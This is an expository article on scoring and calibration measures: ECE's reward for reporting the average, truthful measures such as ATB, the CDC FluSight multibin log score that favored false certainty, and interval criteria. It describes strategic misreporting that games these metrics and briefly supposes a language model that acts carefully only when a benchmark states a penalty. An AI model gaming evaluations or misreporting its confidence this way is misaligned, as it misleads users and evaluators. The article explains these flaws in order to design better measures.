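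Testing across several penalties helps, because a model that adjusts properly to each one can serve users for whom wrong answers do different amounts of harm. But someone has to tell the model which penalty applies, and Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely do. They see closed rubrics as better in this respect, because they are closer to ordinary use. If the model states its confidence instead, each user can apply their own threshold after seeing the answer, which avoids part of the problem. Risk-coverage curves, which plot the error rate against the share of questions answered, also avoid committing to one threshold.

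In the open-rubric experiment, the researchers changed the prompts, added a safeguard, and showed which systems a benchmark would favor. They also did not train a model on open rubrics and then test it on prompts that mentioned no penalty. One added instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined from 63% to 1.5%, so restraint can depend heavily on wording. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, and a benchmark that always states the penalty would not detect this.

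## Expected calibration error and the reward for reporting the average

Users can only apply their own threshold to a model's stated confidence if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual check is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts a model's n answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. If bin j contains nⱼ answers with an average confidence of cⱼ, and a fraction aⱼ of them are right, then

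ECE = Σ (nⱼ/n) · |aⱼ − cⱼ|.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A score of 0 means perfect calibration, and a model that is always wrong with 100% confidence scores 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of five easy ones and a 50% chance on each of five hard ones. It gets all the easy questions and two of the hard ones right, for a total of seven out of ten. The table compares two ways of reporting confidence in these answers.

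| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on easy questions, 0.5 on hard ones (honest) | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.21 |

The honest reports of 0.9 and 0.5 fall into two bins. Each bin is off by 0.1, because the model got 100% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. Always saying 0.7 puts all ten answers into one bin, where confidence and accuracy match exactly. The honest reports could not have had an ECE below 0.10 whatever the results, because the accuracy on five questions can't be closer than 0.1 to either 90% or 50%.

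### Averaging never raises the error

The model's accuracy on these ten questions happened to be exactly 0.7, but the advantage of averaging doesn't depend on that coincidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a model's reports with their mean never raises its ECE, whatever the outcomes are.

The proof for binned ECE takes one line. Let a be the model's overall accuracy and c its mean confidence. If every report equals c, there is only one occupied bin, and the error is

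|a − c| = |Σ (nⱼ/n)(aⱼ − cⱼ)| ≤ Σ (nⱼ/n)|aⱼ − cⱼ|.

The right-hand side is the ECE of the original reports. Averaging lets overconfidence in some bins cancel underconfidence in others. In the example, the easy questions were off by 0.1 in one direction and the hard ones by 0.1 in the other.

To benefit from this, the model needs only the mean of the confidences it would otherwise have reported, not its accuracy on the test. It can estimate that mean from similar questions. The same result holds for squared ECE, so squaring the gaps doesn't fix the problem.

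### What binning changes

ECE was originally defined without bins, by grouping only reports that are exactly equal. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this version heavily penalizes honest reports. Suppose T events have true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If a forecaster always reports 0.5, all the events fall in one group, and the error comes from chance variation in how many of them happen. This error is about 0.4/√T, so it approaches zero as T grows.

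A forecaster who reports the true probabilities almost never gives the same number twice. Each group therefore contains one event, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and each report is off by at least 1/3. The average error is about 0.48, and collecting more events doesn't reduce it. A forecaster who always reported 0.6 would be miscalibrated by 0.1, and would score far better than the truthful one.

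Pooling similar reports into bins greatly reduces this problem. With 1,000 events and ten equal bins, the honest forecaster's expected error falls from 0.48 to about 0.025, but a forecaster who always reports 0.5 still has about half that error, 0.013. *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts* (Lu, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) gives the general pattern. If honest reports spread over m bins, their error on n events is of order √(m/n), while the error of a constant report is of order 1/√n. A larger test shrinks both errors but leaves the honest forecaster's about √m times as large. In the example, the honest reports fall into four bins, so their error is about twice that of the constant report.

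On a large test, binned ECE can distinguish an honest model from a badly overconfident one, but it never gives an honest model a better score than one that always reports its average accuracy. It can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin, such as when a model reports 0.81 when its chance of being right is 0.89, and 0.89 when its chance is 0.81.

Changing the number of bins can reverse how models rank on calibration error. Lu and colleagues trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and measured the calibration of versions saved during training. The more accurate versions had lower calibration error with 2,000 bins but higher error with 20. With many bins, most of the measured error is sampling noise, which is smaller for accurate models, while with few bins, more of it is real miscalibration.

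ECE without bins is also discontinuous, so tiny changes in the reports can change it a lot. If a forecaster who always says 0.5 adds a different tiny amount to each report, the error jumps from nearly 0 to about 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes a smoothed version without such jumps and finds that ordinary binned ECE closely tracks it on existing image classifiers. This is some reassurance about using binned ECE on models that nobody has optimized for it. But the smoothed version still leaves an incentive to average, and Hartline and colleagues prove that another smoothed version, the smooth calibration error, does too.

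### A constant beats the standard recalibration methods

Developers often recalibrate a finished model, adjusting its confidence using held-out data. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested what happens when researchers judge recalibration methods only by ECE and accuracy. They used a vision transformer, a popular image classifier, and split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which span 1,000 categories, into 10,000 for recalibration and 40,000 for testing.

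They compared three standard methods with a deliberately useless one. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before turning them into probabilities. Histogram binning and isotonic regression learn a more flexible map from the model's probabilities to observed frequencies. The useless method, mean replacement, estimates the classifier's accuracy on the held-out images and reports that number as the confidence for every test image.

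| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | infinite | 0.272 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | infinite | 0.241 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. Mean replacement had less than a tenth of the ECE of temperature scaling, the best of the standard methods, without changing any predictions. Results were similar for three other ImageNet classifiers and for smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six cases, mean replacement had the lowest ECE and the worst Brier score. The two methods' ECEs were closest on CIFAR-10, at 0.003 for mean replacement and 0.007 for temperature scaling.

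The large rise in the log penalty is partly a side effect of the experiment's design. Mean replacement supplies a confidence only for the predicted category, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 15% evenly among the other 999. When the prediction was wrong, the correct category had a probability of 0.015%. These cases account for 1.31 of the total penalty of 1.45. Keeping the network's own ranking of the other categories would probably lower the penalty, but users would still have no way of telling which predictions to trust.

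Researchers could easily have overlooked such a method. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it, including early studies of language models answering questions. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed. They propose reporting accuracy together with a proper score and its corresponding calibration error. For the Brier score, this is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition. They prove that the absolute gap used in ECE doesn't come from any score in the family they study, which includes the Brier and log scores.

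They also propose a diagram that plots accuracy against confidence, as existing calibration diagrams do, and adds a band whose width shows how much of the proper score's loss remains after subtracting the calibration error. A separate curve shows how often the model reports each confidence. With mean replacement, all the reports sit at a single point with a very wide band around it.

### Calibration error beside low accuracy

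Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy, and accuracy was low when the test came out. Low accuracy makes the calibration error harder to interpret because, by the inequality above, ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If a model answers 10% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 80%, its ECE is at least 0.70, however well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The model could bring its ECE close to zero by reporting 10% confidence on every question.

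Such an ECE is still useful as a warning, because anyone who took the 80% at face value would be badly misled. But suppose the next version of the model has an ECE of 0.05. It may have learned which of its answers to trust, or only that the exam is hard. (Reinforcement learning can also lower ECE while making confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.)

The Brier score, where lower is better, helps here, but it must be read alongside the model's accuracy. A model that is right 10% of the time and always reports 10% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always reports 50% scores 0.25. The less accurate model scores better because its failures are easier to predict. A fairer comparison is with a(1 − a), the score a model with accuracy a would get by always reporting a. Both models match that baseline, so neither has shown that it can tell which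 of its answers are right.

### Cancelling yesterday's misses

So far, the forecaster has made all its reports before seeing any outcomes. If it learns each outcome before making the next report, it can also use later reports to offset earlier errors.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, which I will describe as a weather forecast. The weather follows a three-day cycle in which the chance of rain is 50% on the first day, 0% on the second and 100% on the third. The forecaster knows this. Here is a run of nine days.

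| Days | Weather | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | rain, dry, rain | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 100% |
| 4–6 | rain, dry, rain | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 100% |
| 7–9 | dry, dry, rain | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 0%, 50% |

The honest forecaster says 50% three times, and it rains on two of those days. Their ECE is (3/9) · |2/3 − 1/2|, or about 0.056. The strategic forecaster says 50% a second time in each cycle, choosing a day they know will be dry if it rained on the first day, or one they know will be wet if it didn't. They say 50% six times in total, and it rains on three of those days, so their ECE is zero.

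Anyone planning a picnic would be worse off with the strategic forecasts. They also have a Brier score of 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083, because they include three extra 50% forecasts on days when the forecaster knew the answer.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure the total error over T forecasts instead of the average. In this example, an honest forecaster's total grows in proportion to √T, since the number of rainy days among the 50% forecasts differs from half by roughly that much, while a strategic forecaster's total stays at zero. The gap under unbinned ECE is much larger if the chance of rain on the uncertain days varies slightly around 50%, so that no two honest reports are equal. The honest forecaster's total is then at least T/12, or 0.083 per forecast, and a strategic forecaster can still get zero.

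A forecaster can lower its measured error by misreporting even if it is never certain of an outcome. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for the smooth calibration error, which pools nearby reports gradually instead of cutting them into bins. For any sequence of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster has a total error of order √T, while some other strategy keeps the total to polylogarithmic order, meaning that it grows only like a power of log T.

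A forecaster can manipulate the smooth measure by shifting each new report to offset the accumulated error. Suppose that every event has a 50% chance, and that more events than expected have happened so far. A forecaster who now says 52% will overestimate by 2 points on average, which offsets some of the earlier underestimation. Because 52% is close to 50%, the smooth measure mostly pools the errors at the two values. For honest forecasters, the average error per forecast still shrinks as 1/√T over T forecasts, so this manipulation matters mainly when ranking forecasters who are all well calibrated.

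Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Their forecaster uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and becomes calibrated in the long run even if an adversary who has seen the same history chooses each outcome. The forecaster must randomize, because an adversary who could predict the next report could make it rain whenever the report was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025), the original method keeps the total ECE over T forecasts to order T^(2/3), so the bound on the average error falls tenfold when the number of forecasts grows a thousandfold. So a long record of good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject.

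### The averaged two-bin error

A calibration measure should be complete, meaning that any calibrated forecaster's error vanishes as the sample grows, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. Recent papers call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes expected error, which for a single forecast is the same as being proper. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because a forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin flip a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 however many flips there are.

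Hartline and colleagues found the first measure with all three properties, for forecasts made before any outcomes are known. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It picks a cutoff q at random between 0 and 1 and splits the reports into those below q and the rest. Within each bin it adds up the differences between reports and outcomes, then squares the sum:

ATB = average over q of (1/T²) · [ (Σ over rₜ < q of (rₜ − xₜ))² + (Σ over rₜ ≥ q of (rₜ − xₜ))² ].

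Here rₜ is the report for event t and xₜ is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Because q varies continuously, the result does not depend on any fixed set of bin edges.

To see why honesty is optimal, take any bin B and let pₜ be the true probability of event t. The expected square of a quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and the variances of independent events add up. So

E[(Σ (rₜ − xₜ))²] = (Σ (rₜ − pₜ))² + Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ),

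where each sum runs over the events in B. The first term on the right is the forecaster's bias in that bin, which is zero for honest reports. The second is noise. Adding up the noise over both bins gives the sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over all T events, and this total is the same however the reports divide the events between the bins. A forecaster who misreports can change which events share a bin, but that doesn't reduce the expected noise, and any bias only makes the score worse.

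Squared ECE fails because it divides each bin's squared sum by the number of reports in the bin, so the honest forecaster's noise adds about the same amount for every occupied bin. Merging four bins into one by reporting the average cuts this noise to about a quarter. ATB avoids this problem by omitting the division.

Hartline and colleagues consider two events whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. Under the smooth calibration error, honest reports have an expected error of 0.234, compared with 0.188 for reporting 50% both times. Under ATB, both strategies have an expected error of 0.094. They tie because the 50% reports are too high by 0.25 for one event and too low by 0.25 for the other, and these biases cancel in the single bin. If the two events instead come at random from a large pool, half with each probability, they may both be 25% events, and then the biases don't cancel. The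 expected error of reporting 50% rises to 0.125, while that of honest reporting stays at 0.094. They prove that honest reporting is the only best strategy whenever the events are a random sample like this.

For a fix closer to existing practice, an evaluator can sort the reports, divide them into bins with equal numbers of reports, and square the gap in each bin. The evaluator has to break ties at random so that a constant report still fills every bin. Every bin is then the same size whatever the forecaster reports, so dividing by bin size no longer creates an incentive.

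### More than two outcomes

Image classifiers choose among many categories, and evaluators usually check only the confidence in the top one. Lu and colleagues show that this can make a truthful measure untruthful, because a forecaster can lower the error by changing which category is on top and the confidence reported for it. Applying the measure to each category separately and averaging the results keeps it truthful, because honest reports have the lowest expected error for every category.

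In one of their examples, the best possible classifier is right with probability 1 − ε and reports that probability. A useless one gives each of k categories a probability of 1/k. With ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the best classifier is right 90% of the time and the useless one 1% of the time. If calibration error is measured on the top category, using equal-count bins and squared gaps, its expected value on n images is 0.09/n for the best classifier and about 0.01/n for the useless one. When the measure averages over all categories, the best classifier's error is less than a fifth of the useless one's.

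On CIFAR-100, the category-by-category version generally ranked models in the same order as several proper scores, with both few and many bins. Lu and colleagues also prove that if one calibrated classifier has at least as good an expected score as another under every proper score, the new measure never ranks it lower, whatever the number of bins.

Proper scores have a similar weakness when they cover only the top category. Chidambaram and Ge describe a classifier that is always wrong but spreads its probability almost evenly over all categories. With 1,000 categories, its top confidence might be 0.2%. The Brier score for that confidence alone is 0.000004, which is nearly perfect, while the Brier score over all categories is about 1.

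This is a problem for language models, which often give one free-form answer and one confidence, with no fixed list of alternatives to average over. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, so an evaluator can't simply apply the multi-category repair, but has to score the answer as well as the confidence.

### Repairs for sequences

ATB assumes that the forecaster can't respond to earlier outcomes. For sequences, Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset that includes each forecast with 50% probability, then averaging over all such subsets. The forecaster doesn't know which past misses will count, so it can't reliably cancel them.

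In the weather example, the strategic forecaster's second 50% forecast cancels the first only if the subset includes both. If it includes only one, the forecaster is off by one half. Over many cycles, the strategic forecaster's expected error is therefore almost the same as the honest one's. In general, the honest error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error any strategy can achieve, which still leaves room for some manipulation.

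Qiao and Zhao also require the measure to limit the losses of anyone who acts on the forecasts. They prove that a complete measure with this property can't be even roughly truthful for every sequence. The conflict arises because, when a decision depends on a threshold, a tiny change in a forecast can change someone's action. It largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the true probabilities, as they might in practice. For that setting, they construct a measure by adding up the misses on all forecasts below a cutoff, taking the worst cutoff, and again using random subsets.

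Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sound and complete calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal for sequences, even when the events are independent. They illustrate the idea with n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/2ⁿ, none of the coins lands heads. The honest forecaster has then said 50% n times without a single success, and goes on to say 100% n times, so the record looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% to the end has n successes in 2n forecasts, which looks perfectly calibrated.

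A measure that ignores the order of events and is good at detecting miscalibration must give the second record a better score, so it rewards lying in that rare case. The full proof extends this to measures that take order into account. It guarantees only a gain from lying that is exponentially small in the number of forecasts, so the impossibility result has little practical importance by itself.

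Gokul and colleagues also show how to get very close to truthfulness. Starting from a suitable calibration error Err, averaged over T forecasts, they define

max(Err − τ, 0) + λ · (Brier score).

The threshold τ removes the penalty for the amount of error that chance normally produces, so an honest forecaster usually has no penalized error to cancel. The small Brier term gives every strategy some expected loss, so any remaining gain from lying is tiny compared with that loss. When Err is the smooth calibration error, both τ and λ can be set to T^(−α) for any α between 0 and 1/2. For large enough T, the honest forecaster's expected score is then within a factor of 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) of the best possible.

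The drawback is that the test is lenient. With α = 1/4 and a million forecasts, τ is about 0.03, so the first term does not penalize any calibration error below 3 percentage points. A larger α makes the test stricter but weakens the guarantee.

### What a truthful calibration measure still does not reward

A forecaster who always reports the base rate is calibrated, so a complete measure must give this forecaster an error that vanishes on large tests, just as it does for a well-informed honest forecaster. A truthful measure removes the advantage of hiding information, but if it is also complete, it can offer only a limited reward for revealing that information.

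For ATB, Hartline and colleagues give the exact size of the reward. A calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by T, the number of questions. Of the first section's two calibrated models, one always outputs 0.7, and the other outputs 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. On 100 questions, their Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.17 give expected ATBs of 0.0021 and 0.0017.

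A difference this small is almost useless for choosing between the two models. Each model's ATB varies by chance by about as much as its average value, and this noise shrinks at the same rate as the difference when the test gets larger. If the questions are a random mix of easy and hard ones, the more informative model gets the better ATB only about 51% of the time by a normal approximation, regardless of test size. It gets the better Brier score about 99% of the time with 100 questions, and more often with a larger test. A developer who selected models by ATB would have little reason to keep one that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

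ATB is much better at detecting miscalibration. Hartline and colleagues prove that it can distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose smooth calibration error is of order 1/√T, and that no measure can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The Brier score alone can't make this distinction, since a score of 0.25 could come from an honest model predicting coin flips or from a model that is always certain but right only 75% of the time.

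## The influenza forecasting contest whose score favoured overconfident forecasts

The log score is strictly proper, but modifying it to give credit for near misses can make overconfidence the best strategy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this modified score from 2015/16 to 2018/19 in FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest it has run almost every season since 2013.

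### What the teams forecast

In those seasons, teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza. Each week they submitted seven forecasts each for the whole country and ten regions. Four were for the percentage in each of the next four weeks. The other three were for the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the percentage at the peak.

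For each of these, a team divided its probability among a fixed set of bins. The timing forecasts had one bin per week. From 2016/17, the percentage forecasts had bins 0.1 percentage points wide. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes these bins as running from 0 to 13%, with one large bin for anything higher.

With bins this narrow, the ordinary log score penalizes small errors heavily. If a team puts most of its probability on 2.3% and the answer is 2.4%, it gets credit only for the probability it put on 2.4%. The answer also changes for months as clinics send in late reports and CDC revises its figures.

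Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018) recount in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* that the organizers consulted the participants and chose a margin of error too small to significantly affect policymakers' decisions. The organizers also wanted a score that policymakers could understand and that a single mistake or data revision could not push to minus infinity.

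### The multibin log score

Let pᵢ be the probability a team gives to bin i, and let y be the bin containing the outcome. The two scores are

log score = ln(p_y)

multibin log score = ln(p_(y−d) + … + p_y + … + p_(y+d)),

where higher is better and d is the number of neighboring bins that count on each side. From 2016/17, d was 1 for the timing forecasts, which allowed an error of one week, and 5 for the percentages, which allowed half a percentage point.

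CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives the example of a team that puts 20% on the season starting in week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season starts in week 45, all three probabilities count, so the team scores ln(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = ln(0.6) = −0.51. The ordinary log score would be ln(0.3) = −1.20. If a team gave no probability to any bin that counted, CDC assigned it a score of −10.

CDC averaged these scores and then took the exponential of the average. The result is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities a team gave to outcomes close to what happened. This is easier to explain to a health official than a log score.

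### Why false certainty wins

Suppose a forecaster believes the season will peak in week 5, 6 or 7 of the year, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These are the expected scores for reporting that belief and for claiming to be sure of week 6, with CDC's floor of −10 applied to both scores.

| Forecast for weeks 5, 6 and 7 | Log score | Multibin log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 (honest) | −1.09 | −0.21 |
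| 0, 1, 0 | −6.00 | 0 |

If the peak comes in week 6, all of the honest forecast's probability falls within the tolerance and it scores 0, the maximum. If the peak comes in week 5 or 7, which happens 60% of the time, only 0.7 of the probability falls within the tolerance and the score is ln(0.7) = −0.36. The honest forecast therefore averages −0.21. A forecaster who claims to be certain of week 6 scores 0 in all three cases. The false claim does at least as well as the honest forecast for every outcome the forecaster considers possible, so it carries no risk of a lower score.

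The score is improper because its tolerance windows overlap. Probability on week 6 earns credit if the peak comes in week 5, 6 or 7. Probability on week 5 earns credit if the peak comes in week 4, 5 or 6, but the forecaster is sure it won't come in week 4, so including that week in the window gains nothing.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that any forecast's multibin score equals the ordinary log score of a blurred version of the forecast, plus the constant ln(2d + 1). The blurred version replaces each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The organisers were in effect blurring every forecast and then applying a strictly proper score. Forecasters could therefore get the best expected score by submitting a forecast sharper than their actual belief, so that the blurred version was as close as possible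 to that belief.

The sharper forecast can look very odd. Here are three of Bracher's examples for the peak week, with the probabilities for weeks 2 to 6 in order.

| Actual belief | Best forecast to submit | Expected score, honest → best |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0 | −0.447 → −0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | −0.637 → −0.462 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | 0, 0.91, 0, 0.09, 0 | −0.417 → −0.256 |

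In the middle row, the forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely peak but gives it no probability, because probability placed on week 3 or week 5 also counts if the peak falls in week 4. In the last row, they think there is a 60% chance that the peak is in week 2 but claim to be 91% sure of week 3.

### Re-optimizing real forecasts

Bracher raised the problem in a 2019 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and, in the extended note, tested it on the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in 2016/17. The team's method had performed very well over several years. Bracher treated each submitted forecast as the team's honest belief, calculated the version with the best expected multibin score under that belief, and scored both versions against what happened.

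| Target | Submitted | Optimized | Increase in probability near the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 | 12% |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 | 6% |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 | 7% |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 | 5% |
| Start of season | −0.39 | −0.33 | 6% |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 | 5% |
| Peak percentage | −0.62 | −0.59 | 3% |

The last column converts the gain to CDC's scale. For forecasts one week ahead, the typical probability the team assigned to values near the outcome rises from 0.74 to 0.83, although the altered forecasts contain no new information about influenza.

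Bracher plots submitted forecasts from December 2016 of when the season would start, and each has a single peak. The optimized versions are narrower and have several peaks, and in one of them the most likely starting week shifts by one week. The optimized one-week-ahead forecasts are made up of separate spikes, so they might give some probability to 2.9% and 3.4% but none to the values in between. Bracher thought such forecasts were unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

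Scores improved on all seven targets, but this result comes from one team in one season, and the gains depend on the forecasts being good to begin with. A team that is already overconfident could lower its score by sharpening its forecasts further.

### The organizers' reply

Reich and colleagues, who included CDC scientists and several of the contest's forecasters, replied to Bracher's letter in the same journal. They had already acknowledged that the score was improper, but they defended it on public-health grounds. They had argued earlier that it measures "accuracy of practical significance".

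There is a good case for giving forecasts credit for being close. A hospital planning its staffing is unlikely to care whether 2.3% or 2.4% of visits are for influenza-like illness, and a forecaster shouldn't score much worse because a clinic filed its report late. If everyone submits honest forecasts, the multibin score measures how much probability a team usually places near the true value, which is something health officials want to know.

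The choice of score also seems to have mattered little at the top of the rankings. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which Reich co-wrote, compared 26 models on the 2016/17 forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. The same three models ranked highest under all six scores, including both log scores. But two related models, FluOutlook-Mech and FluOutlook-MechAug, did fairly well on the multibin score and exceptionally badly on the ordinary log score. Their central estimates were rather accurate, but they gave too little probability to outcomes further away, and the multibin score's tolerance hid much of that overconfidence.

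This comparison is reassuring about the published rankings, but it is weaker evidence about the incentive because most of the forecasts came from teams that weren't trying to exploit the tolerance. Two scores can rank such forecasts almost identically and still reward very different changes to them. The Los Alamos forecasts did well under both scores, yet the multibin score would have rewarded the team for turning them into spikes.

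### Did anyone exploit it?

Bracher strongly doubted that any team had consciously gamed the score, and the most successful team's publications support this. Brooks and colleagues' system at Carnegie Mellon University ranked first of fourteen in 2015/16, when CDC judged entries only by the multibin score. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the same team had the highest overall skill in every season from 2014/15 to 2017/18, so that team must have been the Carnegie Mellon one.

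The winning system was an ensemble, which combined the forecasts of several models. Brooks and colleagues, who designed it, chose the models' weights to maximize the ordinary log score rather than the multibin log score, partly because the ordinary score is proper. They wrote that choosing the weights by the multibin score, or adjusting the finished forecasts to suit it, might have improved their contest result.

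Elsewhere, researchers used the score mainly to measure performance. Bracher lists a dozen papers that adopted it, including one on Ebola. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* used CDC's modified score to assess how much search and other internet data help, and *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* used the eleven-bin version to evaluate a model for areas smaller than CDC's regions.

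Bracher worried more that teams could exploit the score by accident. Forecasters routinely tune their models by testing different settings on past seasons. Suppose a team's honest forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the team tunes only the width. Blurring over eleven bins adds 0.10 to the variance, so the best width to report has a variance of about 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, or a standard deviation of 0.39. The team's stated 95% interval would then contain the outcome about 87% of the time. The score improves by only about 0.025 per forecast, but an automatic search with enough data would find that gain, and the result would look like an ordinary, slightly confident forecast.

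Adjusting an ensemble's weights is a less flexible way to do this, because it can shift probability towards the sharper models but can't produce spikes that none of them contains.

### From bins to intervals

CDC went back to counting a single bin in 2019/20. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* credits the change to Bracher's work and the reply. The floor of −10 remained, and Bracher and colleagues point out that it also makes the log score improper. The effect is tiny, because a forecaster gains by reporting zero for a bin and moving its probability to the others only if that probability is below about e⁻⁹, or 1 in 8,000.

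The contest skipped 2020/21, when there was little influenza, and returned with a new target, the number of people admitted to hospital with influenza. These counts vary so much between places and seasons that it is hard to choose sensible bins in advance. Teams now submit a median and a set of ranges at different confidence levels. CDC scores these forecasts with the weighted interval score, which adds up the widths of the ranges and penalties for outcomes outside them.

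This score is proper, and it still gives credit for being close because the penalty grows with the distance of the miss. It approximates another score, which is the sum of Brier scores for a series of cutoffs when the possible outcomes are whole weeks. In the three-week example, the cutoffs are "the peak comes by week 5" and "the peak comes by week 6". If the peak comes in week 7, this sum gives a loss of 1 point to a forecaster who was certain of week 6 and 2 points to one who was certain of week 5. The expected loss is 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.60 for false certainty about week 6.

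Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models and found that the weighted interval score agreed very closely with the multibin score. The organizers could have used the weighted interval score to get most of the leniency they wanted without giving forecasters an incentive to overstate their confidence.

The way CDC averages the new score may bring back some of the incentive to be overconfident. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* describes dividing each model's geometric mean score by that of a simple baseline. Under a proper score, honest forecasts have the best expected ordinary average, but a geometric mean gives extra weight to near-perfect results. In the three-week example, a forecaster who falsely claims certainty about week 6 gets a perfect loss of 0 whenever the peak comes in week 6, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. The effect is milder for hospital forecasts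 because they rarely match the outcome exactly. If CDC takes the geometric mean over individual forecasts, as its description suggests, a forecaster whose beliefs follow a bell curve could lower that mean by about 7% by reporting a standard deviation 40% too small.

Forecasts can also be overconfident without a bad incentive. Of the 28 models that CDC evaluated in 2023/24, at least 19 had 95% ranges that contained the outcome no more than 90% of the time. Coverage was lowest around the peak in late December, which suggests that many models failed to predict the turn. CDC's ensemble, which takes the median of the submitted forecasts, was among the few with better coverage and outscored 27 of the 28 models.

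Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, reviewed ten seasons of forecasts between 2014/15 and 2024/25. They used a log score for the earlier seasons, which covered influenza-like illness, and the relative weighted interval score for the later ones, which covered hospital admissions. Statistical models generally beat mechanistic and machine-learning models in the earlier seasons, but not consistently in the later ones. Ensembles did better overall, and CDC's was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may have improved their forecasts, but the pattern could also arise if weaker teams dropped out sooner.

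## Prediction intervals and prediction sets that meet their coverage target emptily

An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper limit for a number, such as a wind farm's output thirty minutes from now. FluSight now uses a proper score for such forecasts, but engineers often judge them by two simpler quantities. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and width is the average distance between the limits. Neither is useful alone, because intervals that run from zero to the farm's full capacity cover every outcome, and intervals of zero width are as narrow as possible.

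### Training on width and coverage

Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower upper bound estimation method for construction of neural network-based prediction intervals*, trained a neural network to output the two limits directly. The network minimizes a score called the coverage width-based criterion, or CWC. Let W be the average width as a fraction of the range of outcomes, C the coverage and 1 − α the target, so that α = 0.1 for 90% intervals. Then

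CWC = W if C ≥ 1 − α,

CWC = W · (1 + e^(η(1 − α − C))) if C < 1 − α.

Lower scores are better. The constant η, usually set to 50, controls how severe the penalty for missed coverage is. At that setting and with a 90% target, the score is 2.6 times the width if coverage is 89% and 13 times the width if it is 85%.

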